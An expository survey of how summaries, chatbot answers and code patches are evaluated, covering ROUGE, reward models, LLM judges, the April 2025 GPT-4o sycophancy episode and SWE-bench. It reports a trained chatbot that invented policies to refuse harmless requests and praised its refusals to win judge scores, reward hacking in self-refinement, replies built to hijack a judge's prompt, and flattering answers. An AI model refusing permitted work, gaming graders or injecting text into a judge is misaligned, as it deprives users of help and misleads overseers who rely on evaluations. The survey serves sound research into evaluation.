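In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts rate 16 models' summaries of 100 articles on four scales from 1 to 5. These were relevance (the choice of important content), consistency (factual agreement with the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and coherence (how well the sentences build on one another).

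They then compared ROUGE's rankings of the models with the experts' rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, ROUGE-L scored 0.07 for coherence, 0.15 for consistency, 0.24 for relevance and 0.26 for fluency. ROUGE-1 did better, with 0.25 for coherence and between 0.41 and 0.53 for the others. Most of the automatic measures in the study tracked coherence less well than the other qualities.

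| System | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 36.1 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Pointer Generator | 36.0 | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| ROUGESal | 36.8 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 4.86 | 3.83 |
| Fast-abs-rl | 38.1 | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |
| Bottom-Up | 38.2 | 2.73 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 3.38 |

Fast-abs-rl selects sentences from the article and rewrites them, and its developers used a ROUGE-L reward to train the selection. It beat the article's first three sentences by 2 points on ROUGE-L but scored 1.78 lower on coherence. Its sentences were mostly fluent, with a rating of 4.50, but they didn't fit together well. Bottom-Up has a similar profile, but Fabbri and colleagues describe no ROUGE reward in its training, so the reward may not have caused Fast-abs-rl's low coherence. Researchers who keep whichever design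 scores best on ROUGE may also end up with less coherent summaries.

Chen and Bansal (2018), who introduced Fast-abs-rl in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, asked three online workers per article to compare it with Pointer Generator, and it came out ahead on both relevance and readability. The experts in SummEval, however, rated Pointer Generator higher on coherence and fluency. One possible reason is that Chen and Bansal combined fluency, grammar and coherence in a single readability question. Another is that they used online workers instead of experts. Fabbri and colleagues collected ratings from both groups and found almost no correlation between them. The workers tended to give a summary similar marks on all four scales. The expert ratings also have a weakness, since the three experts agreed closely only after a second round in which they could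 see one another's scores.

ROUGESal is an early example of training on several criteria. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) combined a reward for logical entailment with a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to key phrases. They also kept a supervised objective to protect readability. The experts rated ROUGESal above Pointer Generator on all four qualities, though its ROUGE-L gain was much smaller than Fast-abs-rl's. The systems differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra criteria.

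### Copying whole sentences

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues replaced ROUGE with a reward model trained on human choices. Labellers saw four summaries of a text and picked the best. Their instructions described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and understandable on its own. They described a bad one as containing information not in the text, but did not mention copying.

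The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 60,000 of these choices for each of two collections, CNN/Daily Mail and TL;DR (Reddit posts with their authors' own summaries). The trained models mostly copied from the source text. The table compares them with models that first learned from the reference summaries. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model and collection for accuracy.

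| Training | Whole sentences copied, Reddit / news | Accurate summaries, Reddit / news |
|---|---|---|
| Human choices only | 71% / 98% | 26 / 29 |
| References, then human choices | 6% / 30% | 11 / 20 |

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The untrained model sometimes copied, its copied sentences were true, and training reinforced the copying. The second is that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy, and so rewarded it directly. The second explanation would help explain why labellers preferred the copying models' summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Labellers also narrowly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the copying models' summaries, for 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

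The labellers' idea of a good summary also differed from the researchers'. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two of the researchers agreed about 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time. A high preference rate therefore did not show that the summaries were good by the researchers' standards.

Still, someone quoting a court ruling or following dosage instructions may reasonably prefer the original wording, and the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences into false statements. The copying models were also sensibly selective. They copied the opening words of 78% of all news articles, but of only 1.4% of those that began with a label such as "Winner:". However, a reader who wants a difficult article in simpler language gets little from a copied sentence. The instructions mentioned accuracy but not rewording, and the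 training improved accuracy while reducing rewording.

Choosing a model by ROUGE score would have meant making the opposite trade-off. On news articles, a model trained only on the reference summaries averaged 31.1 across three ROUGE measures, against 28.7 for the copying model, but labellers preferred the copying model 80% of the time.

### Optimising a reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, specified the task more fully. A summary had to convey a Reddit post to someone who could not see it, in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). The labellers' instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, roughly in order of importance. The researchers also trained the labellers and gave them regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers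 agreed with one another.

Copying was no longer a major problem. In the larger of the two models, with 6.7 billion parameters, 46% of word pairs matched the post after training on human feedback, down from 49% before. The better instructions may have helped, but this model had also learned from reference summaries first, which greatly reduced copying in the earlier study too.

To find out how far a reward model could guide training, Stiennon and colleagues optimised several models against an early version of theirs, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Stronger optimisation made them worse while the reward model predicted improvement, and eventually its scores correlated negatively with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall using a gold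 model as the judge instead of people.

One of the most heavily optimised models summarized a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and went on in the same style. Its summaries of other posts reused many of the same phrases and misspellings. Stiennon and colleagues point out that these summaries still give the rough gist. But they lost clarity, concision and style, all of which the labellers' instructions had mentioned. The instructions did not protect these qualities once the model wrote text unlike anything the reward model had learned from. This was an extreme case, since the model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 250, compared with 14 and 18 for the two final models.

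The reward models also had odd preferences without such pressure. About two thirds of the posts in the collection concern relationships, and many ask for advice. The researchers took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't usually seek advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model preferred the version with the added question 66% of the time, and the larger one 25%. Whether a summary should end with a question depends on the post's purpose, but the smaller model had apparently learned to prefer an ending that suited most of the collection.

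Even so, the reward models were much better guides than ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues used each measure to select the best of n summaries per post, with n up to 2,048. Quality peaked at a smaller n with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. ROUGE also became less useful as summaries improved. Its agreement with labellers was about 57% on pairs from the supervised models, but only about 50%, or chance, on pairs from the model trained on human feedback.

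### How much of the gain was length

The limit of 48 tokens set a maximum length but left open how much of it a summary should use. The models trained on human feedback learned to write longer summaries than the human-written ones, so Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much of people's preference for them was due to length. They fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices, using which systems wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. One way to write such a model is

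$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_i - a_j + b\,\log\frac{\ell_i}{\ell_j}$$

where $p$ is the probability that a summary from system *i* beats one from system *j*, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the systems' strengths, $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the summaries' lengths, and $b$ is the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and gives a length-controlled preference.

After correcting for length, the preference for the larger model's summaries over human-written ones fell from about 70% to about 65%, which left roughly three quarters of its lead over an even 50% split. Length also explained about a third of the model's advantage over a supervised model of the same size. The improvement was real, but the uncorrected figures exaggerated how much better the summaries were at the same length.

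A single correction for length can only be approximate, because the relationship between length and quality scores varies with the source of the summary. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their systems on news articles, 100 extra characters went with a rise of 0.87 points on a seven-point quality scale for the larger human-feedback model, but only 0.14 for the human-written highlights. Length also accounted for most of the lead that an article's first three sentences had over the highlights. Those sentences were about 50% longer and scored 0.69 points higher, but only 0.14 higher after an adjustment to equal length.

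People may have good reason to prefer the longer summary. Labellers rated the human-feedback models higher than the supervised ones on accuracy, coherence and especially coverage, and covering more of a post usually takes more words. A reader with room for 48 tokens loses little if the summary uses them all, while someone reading a phone notification might want half as many. The uncorrected figure is appropriate if readers don't mind a few more words, but the length-controlled figure is better if they want the most from a fixed number.

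The reward model's own bias toward longer summaries is harder to defend, because it was stronger than people's. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers edit summaries to improve them, then asked other labellers to compare the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary longer, people and the larger reward model each preferred the improved version about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures). A model trained on this reward would therefore tend to keep words that people would rather cut.

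### Language models as graders of summaries

The summarizers in these experiments were small and simple by 2026 standards, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. Some of the problems had eased by 2020. In SummEval, BART, which learned from large amounts of general text before training on summaries, scored 4.18 for coherence, about the same as an article's first three sentences. The broken sentences in Paulus and colleagues' experiment came from that model and its reward, and a better summarizer need not produce them. The risk of over-optimising a reward model has lasted longer. Wolf and colleagues still measured it in a small language model in 2025.

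SummEval's four qualities remain in use, now often with a language model as the judge. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) includes a prompt for scoring relevance, consistency, coherence and fluency separately from 1 to 5. These criteria cover the readability and accuracy that ROUGE missed, but parts of them are vague. The prompt defines coherence only as "the collective quality of all sentences", whereas SummEval's human annotators were also told that a summary should be well organised and build from sentence to sentence.

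None of the four criteria specifies a reader, a purpose or a length. From a summary of a drug trial report, a doctor might want the dose and the size of the effect, while a patient might want the side effects in plain words. A summary written for one could earn full marks and be of little use to the other.

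## Language-model judges asked only which answer is better

Developers also use language models to grade answers that have no single correct version, such as advice, explanations and essays. Researchers call these models judges, and a judge's prompt can be underspecified too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives an example of a vague judge prompt: "Is Response A or Response B better? Just say A or ..."

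### How a judge produces a score

In pairwise judging, the judge receives a question and two answers, then picks one or, in some versions, declares a tie. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 user instructions, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the win rate of a model *m* over the baseline *b* as

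$$\text{win rate}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\left[f(z_m,z_b,x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an instruction, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the two answers, and $f$ is the judge's probability that $z_m$ is better. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions, the win rate is their average, 60%.

In single-score judging, the judge gives one answer a number. MT-Bench, for example, has 80 questions and a scale from 1 to 10. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) concludes that a prompt should include both a reference answer and a description of each score for the judge's ratings to match people's.

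The order of two answers can also sway a pairwise verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between 2024 and March 2026. The least biased showed almost no preference for either position, while the most biased, Qwen 3 8B, was 19 percentage points away from an even split. A longer prompt may not fix this, because a typical judge prompt, printed in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), already tells the judge to ignore the order. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results is safer.

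### What "better" leaves undecided

The same typical prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but doesn't specify how much each counts. Suppose one answer deserves 9 for accuracy and 4 for brevity, while another deserves 7 and 9. With equal weights, the briefer answer wins 16 to 13. If accuracy counts three times as much as brevity, the more accurate answer wins 31 to 30.

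Judges appear to apply their own weights to the different qualities of an answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had judges rate completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness along with overall quality. Across the models compared, style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, while conciseness scores correlated only weakly. This doesn't prove that style determined the overall scores, since models that write better answers may also write in a better style.

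More detailed instructions can change the kind of mistakes a judge makes without much changing how many it makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models check 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, and the amount of detail in the prompt made little difference to it. But among the judges' errors, the share in which they accepted a wrong answer was 28.9 percentage points lower with detailed prompts. The accuracy figure may be too high, because the "true" labels came partly from the judges' own consensus. The kind of error still matters for training, because a system can learn to repeat wrong answers that a judge accepts.

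Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers under different instructions. The answers came from two models responding to 500 hard coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard, another pairwise benchmark. Arena-Hard's standard instructions call for helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity, among other qualities. Yorke's alternative told the judge to prefer the more accurate answer, even if the other was more helpful.

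| Judge's instructions | Change in total score | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, run again | About 1 point | 21.2% |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% |
| Verdict only, without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% |

An outcome is a win, a loss or a tie. The judge changed a fifth of its outcomes even when nothing else had changed, so most of the 26.9% is noise. Yorke estimates that putting accuracy first changed about 7% of outcomes beyond that noise. Those changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. For coding and mathematics, "better" may already mostly mean "correct", so the choice of criteria could matter more for advice or essays. The verdict-only judge called many more ties, 43.5% compared with 18.5%, but its instructions also left out other steps, such as looking for errors.

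Outcomes were least stable when the two answers were nearly tied. On a rerun of the standard instructions, 43% of tied prompts changed outcome, compared with about 5% of prompts with the clearest winners.

Close calls can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. On 2,391 pairs of MT-Bench answers that experts had compared, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 85% of the time, but its Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.51. Lucky agreement, which Norman and colleagues blame for the gap, would explain only part of it. If luck alone produced agreement one time in three, as they assume, 85% would correspond to a κ of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from pairs that the experts called ties, which the 85% leaves out.

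### Longer answers

When people rate two answers as tied, a judge often picks the longer one. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, reports that when the judge did not also call a tie, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The figure ranged from 54% in Yoruba to 79% in Spanish.

AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because people showed a similar preference. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, however, developers could raise their scores by making models wordier. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimated what each win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Like Stiennon and colleagues' correction for summaries, theirs uses logistic regression:

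$$P(m\text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The θ terms are the models' strengths, φ is the effect of length, and $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of the difference in length, puts that difference on a common scale. $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, and the ψ terms let it affect each model differently. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

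Suppose two models are equally strong, φ is 1, and one model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. If we ignore difficulty, the model with longer answers has a predicted win rate of σ(tanh 1), or about 68%. Removing the length term lowers this to 50%. Because tanh never exceeds 1, making the answers even longer could not raise the predicted win rate in this example above about 73%.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

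| Win rate, raw / length-controlled | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9 / 41.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 64.3 / 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 / 21.6 | 15.8 / 30.2 | 23.2 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 / 18.2 | 15.7 / 25.3 | 24.4 / 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 23.0 | 18.3 / 23.7 | 24.6 / 23.2 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. The correction reduced that range to 10 points and also changed the leaderboard. A version of Mistral that used a preference model to choose the best of 16 answers had a raw win rate of 34.9%, more than twice that of the June 2023 GPT-4. Its answers were also more than twice as long. After the correction, both models had win rates of about 30%.

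The corrected rankings also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). As with the summaries, some of the longer answers may have been more useful, but nobody rated them for this test.

Correcting for length can also create a new way to inflate scores. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only strong answers about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of the length-corrected win rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. Limiting the size of the length effect lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%.

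Evidence on newer judges conflicts. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between length difference and verdict for all 21 of their judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five of the same models on pairs of answers that differed by added filler. On a scale where zero means no preference, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer answer by 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. All five usually preferred a complete answer to one with the end cut off. The filler test is probably the better measure of bias, because in ordinary pairs the longer answer may be better or worse for other reasons. Norman and colleagues used only one judge prompt and warn against concluding that the problem is solved.

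### Giving judges the missing context

Sometimes the user's question is as vague as the judge's instructions. A good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" is different for a healthy adult than for someone with high blood pressure. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. GPT-4o labelled 76% of them open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, with some queries in more than one category.

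For the 1,881 queries that three language models agreed needed more context, the researchers generated follow-up questions with possible answers. In one set, for example, the person asking about coffee might have high blood pressure. The researchers then compared three pairs of models in three ways. In the ordinary test, neither the judges nor the models being compared received this context. In the second, only the judges received it, and the answers stayed the same. In the third, the models also received it and wrote new answers. Five language models judged every query, and three people judged each query in a sample of 100 per pair.

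The table gives the percentage of wins for each model in a pair. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for models and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini 1.5 Flash | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| | Language models | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet / Llama 3.1 405B | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
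| | Language models | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B / Jamba 1.5 Large | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |
| | Language models | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |

When only the judges received context, the language-model judges reversed their ranking of two pairs and turned a near tie into a lead for Llama. Human judges kept the same favourite in all three pairs. Their favourite changed in two pairs, but only when the models writing the answers also received the context. Those comparisons used new answers, so they measure how well each model used the extra information, not whether the original verdicts were wrong. Each human result also rests on at most 100 queries, so leads of about 10 points could be chance.

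Giving context only to the judges raised agreement among the language models by 8 to 11 percentage points, for example from 68% to 78% on GPT-4o and Gemini. Among people, agreement rose by 3 to 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Judges with context also gave fewer reasons based on style, tone or length and more based on content.

Judges can agree more and still choose the wrong answer for the person who asked. If every judge learns that the coffee drinker has high blood pressure, they will probably agree more, but the real user may be healthy. The procedure may also have encouraged agreement among human judges, since those with context had to check both answers against each detail before choosing. The added context does show that some of the original disagreement came from judges imagining different users.

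Without context, a model's judgment also depends on assumptions about the user. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how well GPT-4o's ordinary answers suited different groups. The answers seemed to best suit Western users, people with middle or high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. This evidence is tentative because the correlation between Gemini's ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.28 for income to 0.65 for age.

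### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People can also judge answers without stated criteria. A click on ChatGPT's thumbs-up button records that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was honest or wise. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with training that included a new reward based on these clicks. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please.

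OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

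Automated evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, had generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

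None of the evaluations OpenAI required before release tracked sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A release test for it would probably have been more useful than extra user ratings, because someone who enjoys being agreed with may sincerely rate a flattering answer highly.

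The thumbs-up reward may not have been the only cause. OpenAI initially thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to weaken the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effects worse. Neither account describes an experiment that separates these causes. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

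### When a fuller instruction does not help

Some judges go wrong even with detailed criteria. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) studied 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of a language model judged each essay, scoring it from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Both copies had a rubric covering grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, with sample essays and scores. Human annotators used the same rubric, and three of them graded each version without seeing the others.

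With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which both scores kept rising. The model's weights never changed, so the repeated feedback alone produced the reward hacking.

One printed example is an essay about leading a school choral-speaking team. By the fourth rewrite, the judge's marks had risen from 5 to 9 for style, from 6 to 9 for depth and from 5 to 8 for detail. The rewrites had removed the writer's closing joke about finishing in the top three and added several general sentences about a "leadership philosophy".

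When a separate copy of GPT-3.5 graded the finished essays without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the rubric was probably not the main problem. The gap between judge and human scores was largest when the judge and the writer both saw three earlier rounds, and it became statistically insignificant when the two saw different numbers of rounds. Grading each draft in a new conversation might therefore have helped more than adding criteria. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but human scores also rose in the later rounds, so the essays did improve, though by less than the judge's scores suggested.

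A developer can also write text that manipulates the judge. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted "null models" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. Replies that praised themselves won less than 1% of AlpacaEval comparisons. The researchers designed another reply that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge misidentified the text it was supposed to compare. Its length-controlled win rate was 76.8%, and an automated search for a better opening raised that to 86.5%. The best verified result from a real model at the time was 57.5%.

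The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, length control raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the reply was short. A clearer definition of "better" wouldn't stop this attack, since the judge never compares the real answers. Stopping it requires preventing the judge from treating an answer as part of its own instructions.

Models can learn similar tricks in training without anyone writing them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of Flow-GRPO, adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained chatbots on the smaller judges' scores. When the smaller judges gave a score immediately, the chatbots' training scores approached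 the maximum of 9 while their gold scores eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and neither a KL penalty nor a rubric written for each question prevented it.

Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to solve the problem, because the gold scores rose as well. But when Liu, Yu and colleagues read the answers of one trained chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it was refusing harmless requests. It invented a policy that forbade each request and added a note praising its own refusal. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused to write text of any kind. It won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

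The gold judge's prompt already included rules against manipulative answers. The researchers added rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still failed to detect it. All 100 answers they inspected by hand used the trick.

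## Code benchmarks that grade only by tests

In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, an AI system edits the code of a real project, and the edit counts as correct if it passes tests the system cannot see. Tests can show that a bug is gone, but the project's maintainers also care whether the new code is readable, fits in with the existing code and leaves everything else working.

### What a SWE-bench task contains

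SWE-bench dates from 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request that somebody posted on the project's page. A developer later resolved it with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merged that change, meaning they accepted it into the project. The benchmark's builders kept only merged changes that also modified the project's tests, as Brand and Denain (2025) explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*

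The AI system receives the text of the issue and all of the project's files as they were before the fix. It submits a patch, which is a set of edits to those files. The grader then runs tests that fail on the old code but should pass after the fix, along with tests that already pass and should continue to do so. A patch earns credit only if it passes every test.

OpenAI released a smaller version, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024. Experts had reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 with descriptions that seemed clear and tests that seemed fair. The reviewers judged that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the 500 within an hour.

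One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that, with automatic simplification off, creating a point with whole-number coordinates failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted". *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares two fixes. The human developer found that the check for imaginary coordinates treated every coordinate as imaginary when simplification was off, and corrected the check. An AI tool called CodeStory skipped the check whenever simplification was off. Both patches remove the reported error and pass the benchmark's tests, but with CodeStory's patch, SymPy also accepts points with imaginary coordinates, which the check was meant to prevent.

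Neither the issue nor the tests mentioned that case. They usually leave out several other things that maintainers want:

| Quality | In the issue text? | In the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| The reported bug is gone | Yes | Yes, for the inputs they try |
| Other code still works | Usually not | Only in test files that the human fix changed |
| The patch follows the project's conventions | Usually not | Usually not |
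| The patch is short and changes only what it must | Usually not | No |
| The patch opens no security hole | Usually not | Usually not |

An issue comes with its repository, so it provides more context than the prompt "a photo of a bench". A careful programmer or a model can read the surrounding code and infer how the project names its functions or words its error messages, but doing so doesn't raise the model's SWE-bench score.

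### Would the maintainers merge it?

For a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review patches that had passed the tests. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

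The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. Unlike in ordinary review, the project's automatic checks were unavailable, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because nobody had asked the models to write any.

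Reviewers disagree, so a rejection does not always mean that a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divides every merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers merge 34% of a model's patches, its normalised rate is 50%.

On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points lower than the test score, or 24.2 points lower (standard error 2.7) after normalisation. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 23% would have been good enough to merge, or 33% after normalisation.

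The 68% baseline rests on 47 patches, so it has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's error estimates leave out. Moving the baseline by that much in either direction would put the gap between about 20 and 27 points, so the main result holds. It also held when METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

METR is much less sure that the gap is growing. Across all five models, normalised merge rates improved by 9.6 points a year less than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The estimate also changes greatly with the choice of data:

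| Data included | Average gap (points) | Slower improvement in merge rate (points a year) | Standard error of the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Without GPT-5 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The gap appears in every row. The slowdown almost disappears without GPT-5, and for scikit-learn the sign reverses, which would mean merge rates were catching up.

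Maintainers who rejected a patch chose one of three main reasons: the code was of poor quality (for example, it was wordy or ignored the project's standards), the patch broke code elsewhere in the project, or it did not properly fix the issue even though it passed every test. Only the first reason is a matter of style, so better-written code alone would not close the gap.

Test scores also did not reflect some progress. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 attempts, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, out of roughly 95 each, which makes the three models look nearly equal. But METR describes the step from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as mostly an improvement in code quality, and found GPT-5 substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

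The same pattern appears when METR converts the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers, and GPT-5's was 39 and 2 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the calculation has to extrapolate.

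METR also says that the study does not show a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. Better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems, which is reasonable to expect if the models could follow the projects' standards but were not told to. The models are also old by now. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* noted that the study did not include newer models that programmers were excited about at the time, such as Claude Opus 4.5, and reported that co-author Joel Becker expects gaps of this size to close quickly.

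These results overstate the gains. Successive models did write more code that maintainers would merge, but a model that scored 60% on the tests would have resolved far fewer than 60% of real issues.

### When good code fails

Tests can also be too demanding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

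The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the issue is a request to show type hints in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so a patch that produces correct diagrams with a differently named function fails before the tests start.

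In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three bugs in a function for modular arithmetic. The benchmark's task description covers only the third, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, even if all the tasks OpenAI did not audit are sound. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% in 2025, after checking 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found acceptable patches for only 1 of 27 issues. These results are compatible because an unfair test doesn't distort the score when the patch is bad anyway, and OpenAI deliberately audited the tasks most likely to have unfair tests.

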